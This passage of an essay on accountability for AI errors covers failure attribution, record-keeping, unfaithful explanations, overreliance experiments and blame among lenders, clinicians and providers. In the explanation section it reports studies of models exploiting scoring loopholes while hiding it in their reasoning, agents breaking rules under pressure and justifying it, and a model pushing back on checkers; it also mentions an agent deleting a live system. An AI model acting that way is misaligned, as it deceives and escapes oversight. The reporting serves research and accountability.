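Newer methods do much better. In June 2026, *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of failures by automatically generated teams and 29.1% of failures by a team designed by people. By October, Deng and colleagues had found the exact step in 52.7% of both kinds combined, and the responsible agent in 72.3%. Their method first works out which earlier results each step used, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. Stronger language models do not explain all of the progress, since the same model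 found the exact step only 17.9% of the time when Deng and colleagues simply showed it the whole log.

They scored as high as 80.3% on part of a newer test, Who&When Pro, but that figure may overstate how well the method works. Each failure in this test comes from an error inserted at one step, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found signs of this on another test, which contains both kinds. A simple classifier that read one step at a time tied with the language model GPT-4.1 overall, because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones.

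Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They replayed the runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished the task. By convention, researchers label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and it usually comes at the end. A rule that always picks the last step was therefore right between 67% and 96% of the time on their data. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. They also found that several published methods clearly outperform such rules on other data.

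A company can't rely on a method that is right about half the time when it explains an error to an affected person or a court. Such a method can still save an investigator a lot of reading, since Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the mistake in about 72% of cases. Simple checks may also help if the record is good enough. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) applied a fixed set of rules to a record of every tool call. The rules matched a human judge's verdict in 24 of 27 cases but caught only three of the six with real problems.

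Finding the step where an error occurred does not show which person or company should answer for it. Medsker and Virmani argue that by the time an agent deletes a company's live system, people have already defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. A log that starts with the agent's first step leaves out these decisions, so the company should also record who gave the agent its permissions, and when.

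### What the records cost

Decision records for a model like the lender's need little storage. If each record is 50 kilobytes, a million decisions need 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. An agent that reads long documents and takes screenshots might need a thousand times as much. The lender can save space by storing each model version and policy manual once and noting in each record which of them applied.

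Privacy is a harder problem, because the records contain people's incomes, debts and perhaps letters about illness or divorce, and a thief could take them all at once. The GDPR allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep them only as long as it needs them, so the lender may not save everything forever just in case. It could reasonably keep each record until the deadlines for complaints and lawsuits have passed, and let only the people who handle disputes open it. Deleting records sooner would protect applicants' privacy, but it would destroy evidence that applicants would need if they discovered a mistake late.

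The last two rows of the table also record the loan officer's behaviour. The lender can use the times she opened and closed an explanation to measure how fast she works. If it does, she may leave explanations open without reading them, and the record will no longer show whether anyone checked the result. The lender could promise to consult these entries only when somebody disputes a decision, and ask staff representatives to help enforce the promise.

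But such records can also protect staff. At Lepton, the keystroke data cleared the sub-postmaster. Horizon's records were unfair because they tracked the sub-postmasters much more closely than the engineers who could alter their accounts. A lender that logs its officers' clicks should also log every change its managers make to the cut-off, and require the provider to log every change to the model.

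## When explanations mislead the people who rely on them

With complete records, the lender can rerun a disputed decision and see what changes the result. Its loan officers seldom have time for that, so they read the explanation on the screen, which can mislead them in two ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model did. Or it may describe the model correctly and still lead an officer to a worse decision than she would have made without it. An engineer can find the first problem by testing the model, but finding the second requires comparing the decisions officers make with and without the explanation.

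### Two explanations of one score

Tools often explain an opaque model by building a simpler approximation of it. LIME, a popular example, generates fictional applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation describes that formula, which may not behave like the model.

Suppose the lender now uses an opaque model that takes a flat 2 points off the score of anyone who has missed two or more payments. Our applicant's file wrongly shows three missed payments, and she scores −2.5. With the correct figure of one, she would score −0.5 and pass the cut-off of −1.0.

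If the tool only generates applicants with two, three or four missed payments, they all lose the same 2 points, and the tool reports that missed payments make no difference. If it generates one applicant for each number from zero to six, the best-fitting straight line falls by about 0.36 points per missed payment. Correcting her file would then seem to raise her score by only 0.7 points, to −1.8, still too low for a loan. Either explanation would lead the lender to think the false record was harmless, when it was the reason she was refused.

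The tool's arithmetic is correct in both cases. The two explanations differ because they cover different ranges of applicants, and neither matches the model because a straight line can't represent a sudden step. Running the model itself with one missed payment would show its actual output.

Explanations can also differ by chance. With 20 inputs, Shapley values are averages over more than two quintillion possible orderings of those inputs, so tools usually estimate them from a random sample. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that two runs of such a tool can therefore pick out different features as important for the same applicant and model.

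### Asking a language model why it made a mistake

A language model's explanation of its own output may be made up. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters, and the summary leaves out a letter in which our applicant disputed the missed payments. An officer asks why, and the model replies that the letter arrived after the deadline. The model generates this reply as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the reply reflects what caused the omission.

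*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example of a misleading explanation. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the sum at around 92, while another determined that it had to end in 5. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

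Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but the working often omits something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, tested for such omissions by asking models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the loophole more than 99% of the time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it in their working less than 2% of the time.

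These models are old now, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A long calculation might leave more of a trace. But newer models may show less of their working even on difficult tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

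*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) tested agents on tasks that they could not complete within the rules, so the right response was to refuse. In one task, the rules forbade flights, but only a flight could get the user there in time. Jiang and Tang found that agents under such pressure tended to break the rules and write justifications for it, and that models with better reasoning got worse faster. According to Jiang and Tang, the justifications stay fluent but reveal less about how the agent decided. If so, an agent's explanation is least reliable when the agent is under pressure to break a rule, which is also when people have most reason to ask for one.

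Pressing a model for a better answer may not help either. *Persuasion Bombing*, a study described by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, found that when professionals tried to check a model's output, the model could push back and try to persuade them.

The officer can still use the model's reply as a lead. If it gives a deadline as the reason, she can put an earlier date on the letter and ask for the summary again. She should test each date perhaps 20 times, because a language model's output varies by chance. If the letter is missing from the summary just as often with the earlier date, the deadline was not the reason.

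### Reasons that made people reject good ideas

A faithful explanation can also do harm, because a good argument may make a wrong recommendation harder to resist. The largest test of this with experienced evaluators is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment in which 228 people made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the participants were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

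People who saw a recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to decide as the AI advised, according to the abstract reproduced by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care. The conference version gives the figure as "19%", but percentage points fit the other figures better. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that people working alone agreed with the AI 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% in both groups with AI. The recommendation alone therefore seems to account for most of the change.

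The rationales mattered most when the AI advised rejection. They made people more likely to follow this advice, including when it was wrong. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper as finding that rationales had this effect while "substantially increasing false negatives". A false negative here was an idea that an evaluator rejected and an independent panel of experts would have advanced. (The panel could be wrong too, as nobody knows how the rejected ideas would have turned out.)

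The two versions differ on how much the AI helped. In the conference version, people made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, and adding rationales did not improve decisions further. In the later version, the recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

A lender might not notice this problem. Okoone reports that the rationales also reduced the number of weak ideas that people let through. If the rationales affected loan officers the same way, the officers would approve fewer people who later default and refuse more people who would have repaid. The lender would see the fall in defaults but not the mistaken refusals, so it could easily conclude that the rationales had made its officers better judges.

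An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), includes a more encouraging result. People who looked more closely at the AI's objections on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when the AI gave a rationale. A written reason may do less harm when the reader can check whether it is true.

### More reliance but no more accuracy

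If most of this harm comes from flowery or pushy language, the lender could ask its language model for plainer text. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether an explanation's style matters. Their 320 online participants each made 20 predictions about either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

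The neutral explanations raised reliance the most, with people following the AI significantly more often than when they saw the prediction alone. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive explanations, and the extreme ones seem to have put some people off. None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. Plain language therefore did not protect people from being misled, at least in this experiment.

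An explanation can lead people to follow a fairly accurate AI more often without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without an explanation, people follow it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. They are right in 68 cases, 56 by following good advice and 12 by rejecting bad advice. With an explanation, they follow 83% of the good advice and 67% of the bad. They now agree with the AI in 78 cases instead of 74, but they are still right in only 68, because they follow good advice in two more cases and bad advice in two more.

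Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern in an analysis they had not planned in advance. When people saw explanations, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when it was wrong.

GPT-4o wrote these explanations itself, so they may not have been faithful. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) instead used Shapley values calculated from the model. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, and about half of the participants saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong about half of the cars. They counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice (harmful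 switches) and how often they gave up a wrong judgement to follow correct advice (helpful switches).

People's sense that they understood the AI's reasoning seems to have influenced harmful switches in opposite directions. The direct link was negative (−0.26). But people who felt they understood the AI also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches (+0.21 and +0.22), making the overall association positive (+0.17). The association with helpful switches was almost the same, so people who felt they understood the AI mainly changed their minds more.

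This evidence against explanations is weaker than it first appears. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they surveyed people's feelings and attitudes afterwards, so they can't be sure what caused what. The correlation between receiving an explanation and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. A cautious reading is that the explanations did not help, and trust and a shifted sense of responsibility may be part of the reason.

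Another 2026 experiment, by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, was first reported under the title *The Persuasion Paradox*. Participants recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In August the researchers changed the title, removed the word "persuasion" and reported that the differences between their four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = .055). They now conclude that no kind of support works for every task. Showing an officer a probability may still be better than showing a paragraph of reasons, but this experiment does not establish that.

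### Explanations that people could check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people follow wrong advice because checking it is too much work for too little reward. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

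Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes a study in which people solved mazes with help from an AI. Some participants saw the AI's answer with written turn-by-turn directions, which did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. Others saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, in a colour that changed where the route ran through a wall, so anyone who looked could see that such a route was impossible. This reduced overreliance, especially on the hardest mazes, but made no difference on easy ones, which people could solve without help.

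Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. However, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found no consistent benefit from higher stakes. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews. Participants earned $0.50 for each correct answer, and in some rounds also lost $0.80 for each wrong one. The threat of a loss made people spend 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer on the AI's advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. When the advice came with no explanation, or with one written by ChatGPT, the threat made people slightly more likely to abandon a correct judgement if the AI disagreed.

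The two results are consistent if higher stakes help only people who can check the AI's answers. Anyone can see a wall across a route, but people can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 55% of the time, so extra effort helps them little. When participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus, they took only 20 seconds on average, relied more on the AI, and were less accurate.

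ChatGPT's explanations in this experiment were unfaithful by design. A much simpler program had classified the reviews, and Haduong and Smith then asked ChatGPT to explain each label. It could have justified the opposite label just as well. People who read these explanations were still slightly more accurate than people who read none. An explanation can evidently help someone decide without being true of the model, but the lender could not use such an explanation to account for a decision.

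Loan files are less obvious than mazes, but the lender can still make explanations easier to check. An officer can't do much with "limited financial stability". If the screen instead shows "three missed payments, from the credit bureau's report of 3 March" and links to the entries, she can compare them with the applicant's bank statements. That takes a minute or two and could reveal that two of the payments belong to someone else. It wouldn't help her notice that the weights are wrong, because she has nothing to compare them with.

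### An illusion of accountability

Martens and colleagues argue that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability". An organisation that gives reasons looks as if it has accounted for its decision, so a regulator or applicant who receives a plausible answer is likely to stop asking, even if the answer is false or incomplete. A bad explanation could therefore leave people worse off than none, because the question would have stayed open if, for example, a lender had admitted that it could not explain a loan refusal.

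An organisation can also mislead people with a true explanation, because one decision usually has several correct explanations and the organisation can choose which to give. In one of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less money. It does not mention that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. In another, a carmaker blames a crash of its self-driving car on bad roads and human error, which both contributed, but leaves out that the car braked late.

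The experiments give this argument some support. A company can truthfully say that a trained person saw the AI's reasons and approved every decision, but in Lane and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasons became more willing to approve wrong rejections. Chan found that many people avoid explanations altogether, so the existence of an explanation does not show that anyone read it.

Defenders of explanation can reply that this evidence counts only against untested explanations. Martens and colleagues largely agree. They call explanations vital and blame the harm on defects such as being unfaithful, unstable, irrelevant or too complicated for the reader. Developers can look for these defects and often fix them. The maze experiments also show that a well-designed explanation can help people catch a model's mistakes.

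This answers the experimental evidence fairly well, since each experiment tested particular explanations on a particular task. It is less convincing about selective explanations. The bank's statement about income would pass any test of faithfulness, because the applicant would have got the loan under those conditions. To catch the bank, outsiders need to run their own tests on the model, for example by changing only the applicant's gender. A regulator that accepts whatever explanation the lender selects is more exposed to the illusion that Martens and colleagues describe than a regulator that can run the model itself.

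Martens and colleagues point out that the people who receive explanations currently have to judge their quality themselves. An applicant has little chance of doing this. They would rather require developers to disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance.

### What to test

The lender should test an explanation before its officers rely on it, starting with faithfulness. It can change each input the explanation names and see whether the model's score moves as the explanation implies. It should also change inputs the explanation leaves out. The stand-in for the opaque model would fail, since it predicts that correcting the file will raise our applicant's score by 0.7 points and the actual increase is 2. For a language model, the lender can add a remark that changes the answer, as Anthropic's researchers did, and count how often the explanation mentions it. The test cases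 should include many of the model's mistakes, because an explanation that fits its correct results may not fit its errors.

The lender then has to find out what officers do with the explanation. Suppose it takes 200 past applications on which the model was right 160 times and wrong 40 times, and gives them to three groups of officers. All three groups see the model's recommendation. The first gets no explanation, the second gets a written rationale, and the third gets a list of facts and their sources. Here are some invented results, averaged for each group.

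| What the officers did | No explanation | Written rationale | Facts with sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed a possible error, out of 40 real ones | 20 | 12 | 28 |
| Correctly overrode the model | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Wrongly overrode the model | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Made the right final decision, out of 200 | 168 | 164 | 176 |
| Agreed with the model, out of 200 | 176 | 188 | 168 |

A lender that measured only agreement would choose the written rationale, which produces the worst decisions. Counting noticed errors separately from correct overrides shows where officers need help. Officers who notice an error but still follow the model may lack the authority to depart from it or a way to find the right answer. The lender must also count wrong overrides, or an officer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Explanations can also cause wrong overrides. Martens and colleagues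 imagine a credit officer who receives 20 Shapley values, can't make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved her decisions.

The test conditions should resemble ordinary work. Officers who normally handle 40 applications a day should do the test at that speed, since Haduong and Smith's participants did worse in a hurry. The lender also needs cases with known answers, such as old loans that borrowers repaid or defaulted on, and files with deliberate mistakes.

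Asking officers which explanation they prefer is no substitute for testing. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those designs forced them to think, for example by making them wait before seeing the explanation. Matschak and colleagues similarly suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The lender could test this in the same way, and it should again count overrides of both good and bad advice, because participants in the earlier experiment who had to think for themselves followed less of both.

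## Who is blamed when a model errs, and how explanations change it

Suppose the lender has tested its explanations and put the best one on its officers' screens, and an officer still refuses our applicant because of missed payments that were another woman's. The lender can say the officer should have checked, because the screen showed three missed payments and the source of that figure. Without the explanation, the lender would have had a weaker case against the officer.

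### Nobody to blame, or the nearest person

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible. People usually hold either a machine's maker or its operator responsible, depending on who had control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everybody knows what a lit candle does, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. On this view, an operating manual transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator by telling her how the machine will behave.

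No manual can fully describe a machine that changes as it learns. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own settings since it was installed.

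In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. It is probably the main point for a lender, whose managers chose the model, decided how thoroughly to test it, and set the cut-off. They can deserve blame for those choices even if nobody could have predicted a particular error. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* notes that several philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist at all. One of them, Tigard, thinks there is no gap once the concepts are clear.

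The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a different danger the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers.

MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, part of a guide to failures of AI, describes how Boeing initially blamed foreign pilots for the 737 MAX crashes. But a sensor had malfunctioned, the software was faulty, and Boeing had sold a safety feature as an optional extra. The pilots' manual did not mention the software, and they had seconds to respond to a system they did not know existed. By Matthias's reasoning, Boeing could not pass responsibility for the software to the pilots with a manual that left it out.

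The same error can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. Perhaps nobody deserves the blame, or only people far from the decision do, but the loan officer is blamed anyway because she signed the letter. The sub-postmasters blamed for errors caused by Horizon's bugs were in much the same position.

### Which gaps an explanation could close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems that people tend to treat as one. The first three columns below follow their analysis, and the last shows whether explaining a model's output would help.

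| Gap | What is missing | Example | Would an explanation close it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed for a wrong | A crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Sometimes, if it arrives in time and the person can act on it |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis | Largely, if it is faithful and she understands it |
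| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A government that relies on a private company's AI system | Only a small part |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers who look only at an AI system's technical benefits | Hardly at all |

The timing of an explanation matters for culpability. An explanation given after the decision cannot supply knowledge that Herbert, the hiring manager, lacked when he rejected April, but it may help investigators find out whether someone else was careless.

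Public accountability requires more than explaining a single output. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because a contractor's model predicted fraud. The office can truthfully explain that an unreported change of address raised her score. A parliamentary committee would also want to know why the office let the contractor choose the threshold for predicting fraud, which the explanation doesn't cover.

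Active responsibility depends on what people want to know. Chan's participants could have learned whether race and gender had influenced a rating, but many preferred not to look. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that promoters of explainable AI risk "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone can solve a social problem. They give a similar warning about lawyers who propose new liability rules without saying how people's habits should change.

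### Whether explanations move the blame

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that the explanations a system gives after a decision could direct blame at two wrong targets. Their paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiment of its own.

Explanations can wrongly shift blame to the system itself or to the affected person. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, blame responds to the reasons behind what someone did. A system that appears to give reasons may therefore look like something one can blame, and its designers may escape attention. The affected person can also seem responsible. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned $72,500. The refusal now looks like something she could have avoided, although she had no control over the model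 or the false record. Designers also choose which explanations people see, so they could encourage either mistake.

Lima and colleagues still want explainable systems. They recommend models that people can understand directly rather than opaque ones with explanations added later, and they want the law to set designers' duties in advance.

Three of them, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, then tested part of this argument. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports their three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, 209 participants read about an AI system that rejected Taylor's application for a software developer job. Some read no explanation, some read that the system rejected her because she lacked experience, and some read that it rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company using it each deserved, from 0 to 6.

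The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed anyone. The explanation about gender made them blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the company. Which version people read accounted for about 17% of the variation in blame for the developer, 8% for the company, and about 1% for the AI, which could be due to chance.

The other two experiments were set in a hospital, where an AI system classified a seriously ill patient as non-critical. In some versions she died after waiting eight hours. Her death increased the blame on the hospital more than the blame on the developer or the AI, while an explanation that revealed discrimination mainly affected the blame on the developer. Across all three experiments, an explanation that revealed no discrimination left the blame on all three about the same.

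These results count against the prediction that explanations make people blame the machine. They also weaken the fear that a blamed machine shields its makers, since participants who thought machines could be blamed put slightly more blame on developers too. (Lima and colleagues do cite an early study in which people blamed users less when a machine explained its mistake.)

But the experiments did not test the crumple zone. The "user" was a company or a hospital, the AI made the decision alone, and the story included nobody like the loan officer. Participants also did not say how much they blamed Taylor, so the worry about affected persons remains unresolved.

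### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how people blame an individual end user in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions with no AI, with an AI that had also missed the problem, or with an AI that had found it. Some who read about an AI also learned how often it was wrong.

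In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed every time. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty".

When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants the AI's *false omission rate* reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. This rate is the proportion of scans the AI passes as clear that actually show the condition. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and sympathize more with a radiologist once they learn it isn't. A low rate could also help the radiologist, because if the AI seldom misses bleeds, one that it missed was probably hard to see.

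To defend dismissing an AI's warning, a radiologist needs to show what share of its warnings are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 19 of them, but also 49 of the 980 healthy scans. So 49 of its 68 warnings, or 72%, are false, while only one of the 932 scans it passes as clear shows a bleed. A juror who hears only that the AI catches 95% of bleeds may think it reckless to dismiss its warning. A hospital that never measured these rates on its own patients can't offer its radiologist this defence.

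How the radiologist worked also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed bleeding on a scan that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when he read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The second reading didn't help the patient, but it showed jurors that he had formed his own view and then taken the warning seriously.

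Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, points out that radiologists now have a reason not to disagree with AI, because it will count against them if they disagree and are wrong. If the radiologist in the invented example protected himself by ordering further tests after every warning, 49 healthy people in every 1,000 would have tests they didn't need.

These were short written cases, without lawyers or jury deliberation, and none tested an explanation of the AI's result. A picture marking the suspected bleed might have made jurors even harsher or shown them how faint the sign was.

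### Whether following the AI is an excuse

The loan officer might hope that "the AI recommended it" will protect her. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) compared this excuse with having followed a person's advice. Decision-makers in the study could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice from another person or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the decision-makers, who lost three points for each one spent.

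Evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points punishing someone who had kept everything without advice. They spent 4.3 when either a person or the AI had advised keeping everything. When the advice had been to share, they spent about six, with no significant difference between AI and human advice. Following bad advice therefore reduced the punishment only a little, and ignoring good advice increased it, whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

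Evaluators held people slightly more responsible for selfish choices when the advice came from AI rather than a human. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), the average was 36 for AI advice and 38 for human advice. This difference was too small to affect the punishment. The experiment was about selfishness, and people may be more forgiving of a loan officer who makes an honest mistake.

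A medical experiment comes closer to a case of honest error. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American and 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's advice about the chemotherapy dose. The physicians' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople.

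When the AI advised the standard dose, all three groups found it more reasonable for the doctor to accept the advice than to reject it. On average, Americans rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74, and German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI advised an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made little difference to the ratings. A doctor who rejected the standard dose was also departing from normal practice, so these results don't show that people simply favour obedience to AI.

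### Is an explanation a way of handing over liability?

The loan officer may suspect that the lender gave her explanations mainly so that it could blame her later. Matthias's account of manuals partly supports her suspicion, since it holds that an operator becomes responsible by being told what to expect. The mock jurors were also harsher on a radiologist who had ignored a correct warning than on one who had no warning. If the lender records what was on her screen, it can prove that she had the facts.

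In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, however, an ordinary explanation did not increase the blame on the organisation using the AI. In Bernstein's work, information about the AI's errors reduced the blame on the radiologist. None of the experiments discussed here compared the blame on end users who had seen an explanation with the blame on those who had not, so the officer's suspicion remains largely untested.

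An explanation does not usually shift legal liability to the person who reads it. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, and a provider that is strictly liable for a defective product remains liable even if it explained the product. Several parties can also be liable for the same harm. An explanation could still matter in a claim that someone was careless, because it affects what that person could have known.

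An explanation can therefore take away the officer's excuse, which is fair if it also gives her a real chance to catch the mistake. If her screen shows only a vague phrase she can't check, but she has to tick a box confirming that she has reviewed the reasons, the tick does little except create evidence against her.

The lender can tell from its test of the explanations whether officers have a real chance of catching the model's errors. If trained officers working at normal speed miss most errors of a certain kind, it would be unfair to discipline one of them for missing another.

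### When it is fair to hold the end user responsible

Before holding the officer responsible for following a wrong result, the lender should have given her adequate information, time and training, and the authority to refuse it. Much of this is beyond her control, so each condition creates duties for others.

| What the officer needs | What the deployer owes her | What the provider owes the deployer |
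| --- | --- | --- |
| Information: the facts behind the result and the model's known weak points | To pass on warnings and check them against its own applicants | Error rates, known failures and notice of changes |
| Time to check the cases that need it | A workload and targets that allow for checking | Explanations that people can check quickly |
| Training on this model's mistakes | Practice cases, and a test of whether officers catch the errors | Examples of real errors, updated when the model changes |
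| Authority to refuse to follow the result | Written permission, and someone to take over difficult cases | A system that lets people stop or reverse a result |

Human review of a system's decisions is not enough without training and an understanding of how often the system is wrong. MITRE describes how the British government used voice recognition in 2014 to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants. Employees checked every recording the system flagged, but they had too little training, and the government did not understand how often the system was wrong. It cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. The employees would have been easy to blame because they had checked each case, but the government had decided how to train them and what to tell them.

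Training can make a large difference where the other conditions hold. According to MITRE, teaching pilots what the automation could do and how to work with it significantly reduced crashes in the early days of automated flying.

Staff should also learn what they are answerable for, and many don't know. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports a 2026 survey of 109 professionals at one Romanian healthcare centre, who averaged 11.6 out of 20 on an index of AI liability knowledge. Those who scored higher were more confident about disclosing errors. The survey can't show that knowledge caused the confidence, but people unsure whether they will be blamed have a reason not to disclose an error.

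People with the authority to override a model have to be allowed to be wrong for good reasons. Suppose a loan officer overrides the model because an applicant's bank statements contradict the file, and the applicant later defaults. If the lender judges her only by the default, she will learn to follow the model, much as Baird fears radiologists will.

When a condition is missing, responsibility should go to whoever failed to provide it. If the provider hid a known weakness, the officer and the lender both have a good excuse. If the provider disclosed it and the lender never told its staff, only the officer has one. Under this rule, a lender gains nothing by keeping its officers ignorant or rushed. An officer who had all four conditions but never opened the explanation can't use her ignorance of its contents as an excuse. If she lacks time, she should tell her manager, who is then responsible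 if nothing changes.

Organisations need to assign responsibility for a model before they use it. Agyei (2026) finds in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for buying, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI is not always clearly allocated, and proposes assigning it for every stage of a system's life. The proposal also covers how hospitals investigate incidents, inform patients and offer them redress.

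Some errors will remain even when everyone has done their part. Matthias accepts that when an accident is nobody's fault, society sometimes shares the cost. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* suggests that the people involved could instead take responsibility jointly, even though none of them is to blame. A hospital and its provider could agree before launch which will explain such an error to the patient and which will pay for it. The patient would then get an answer without first having to prove fault.
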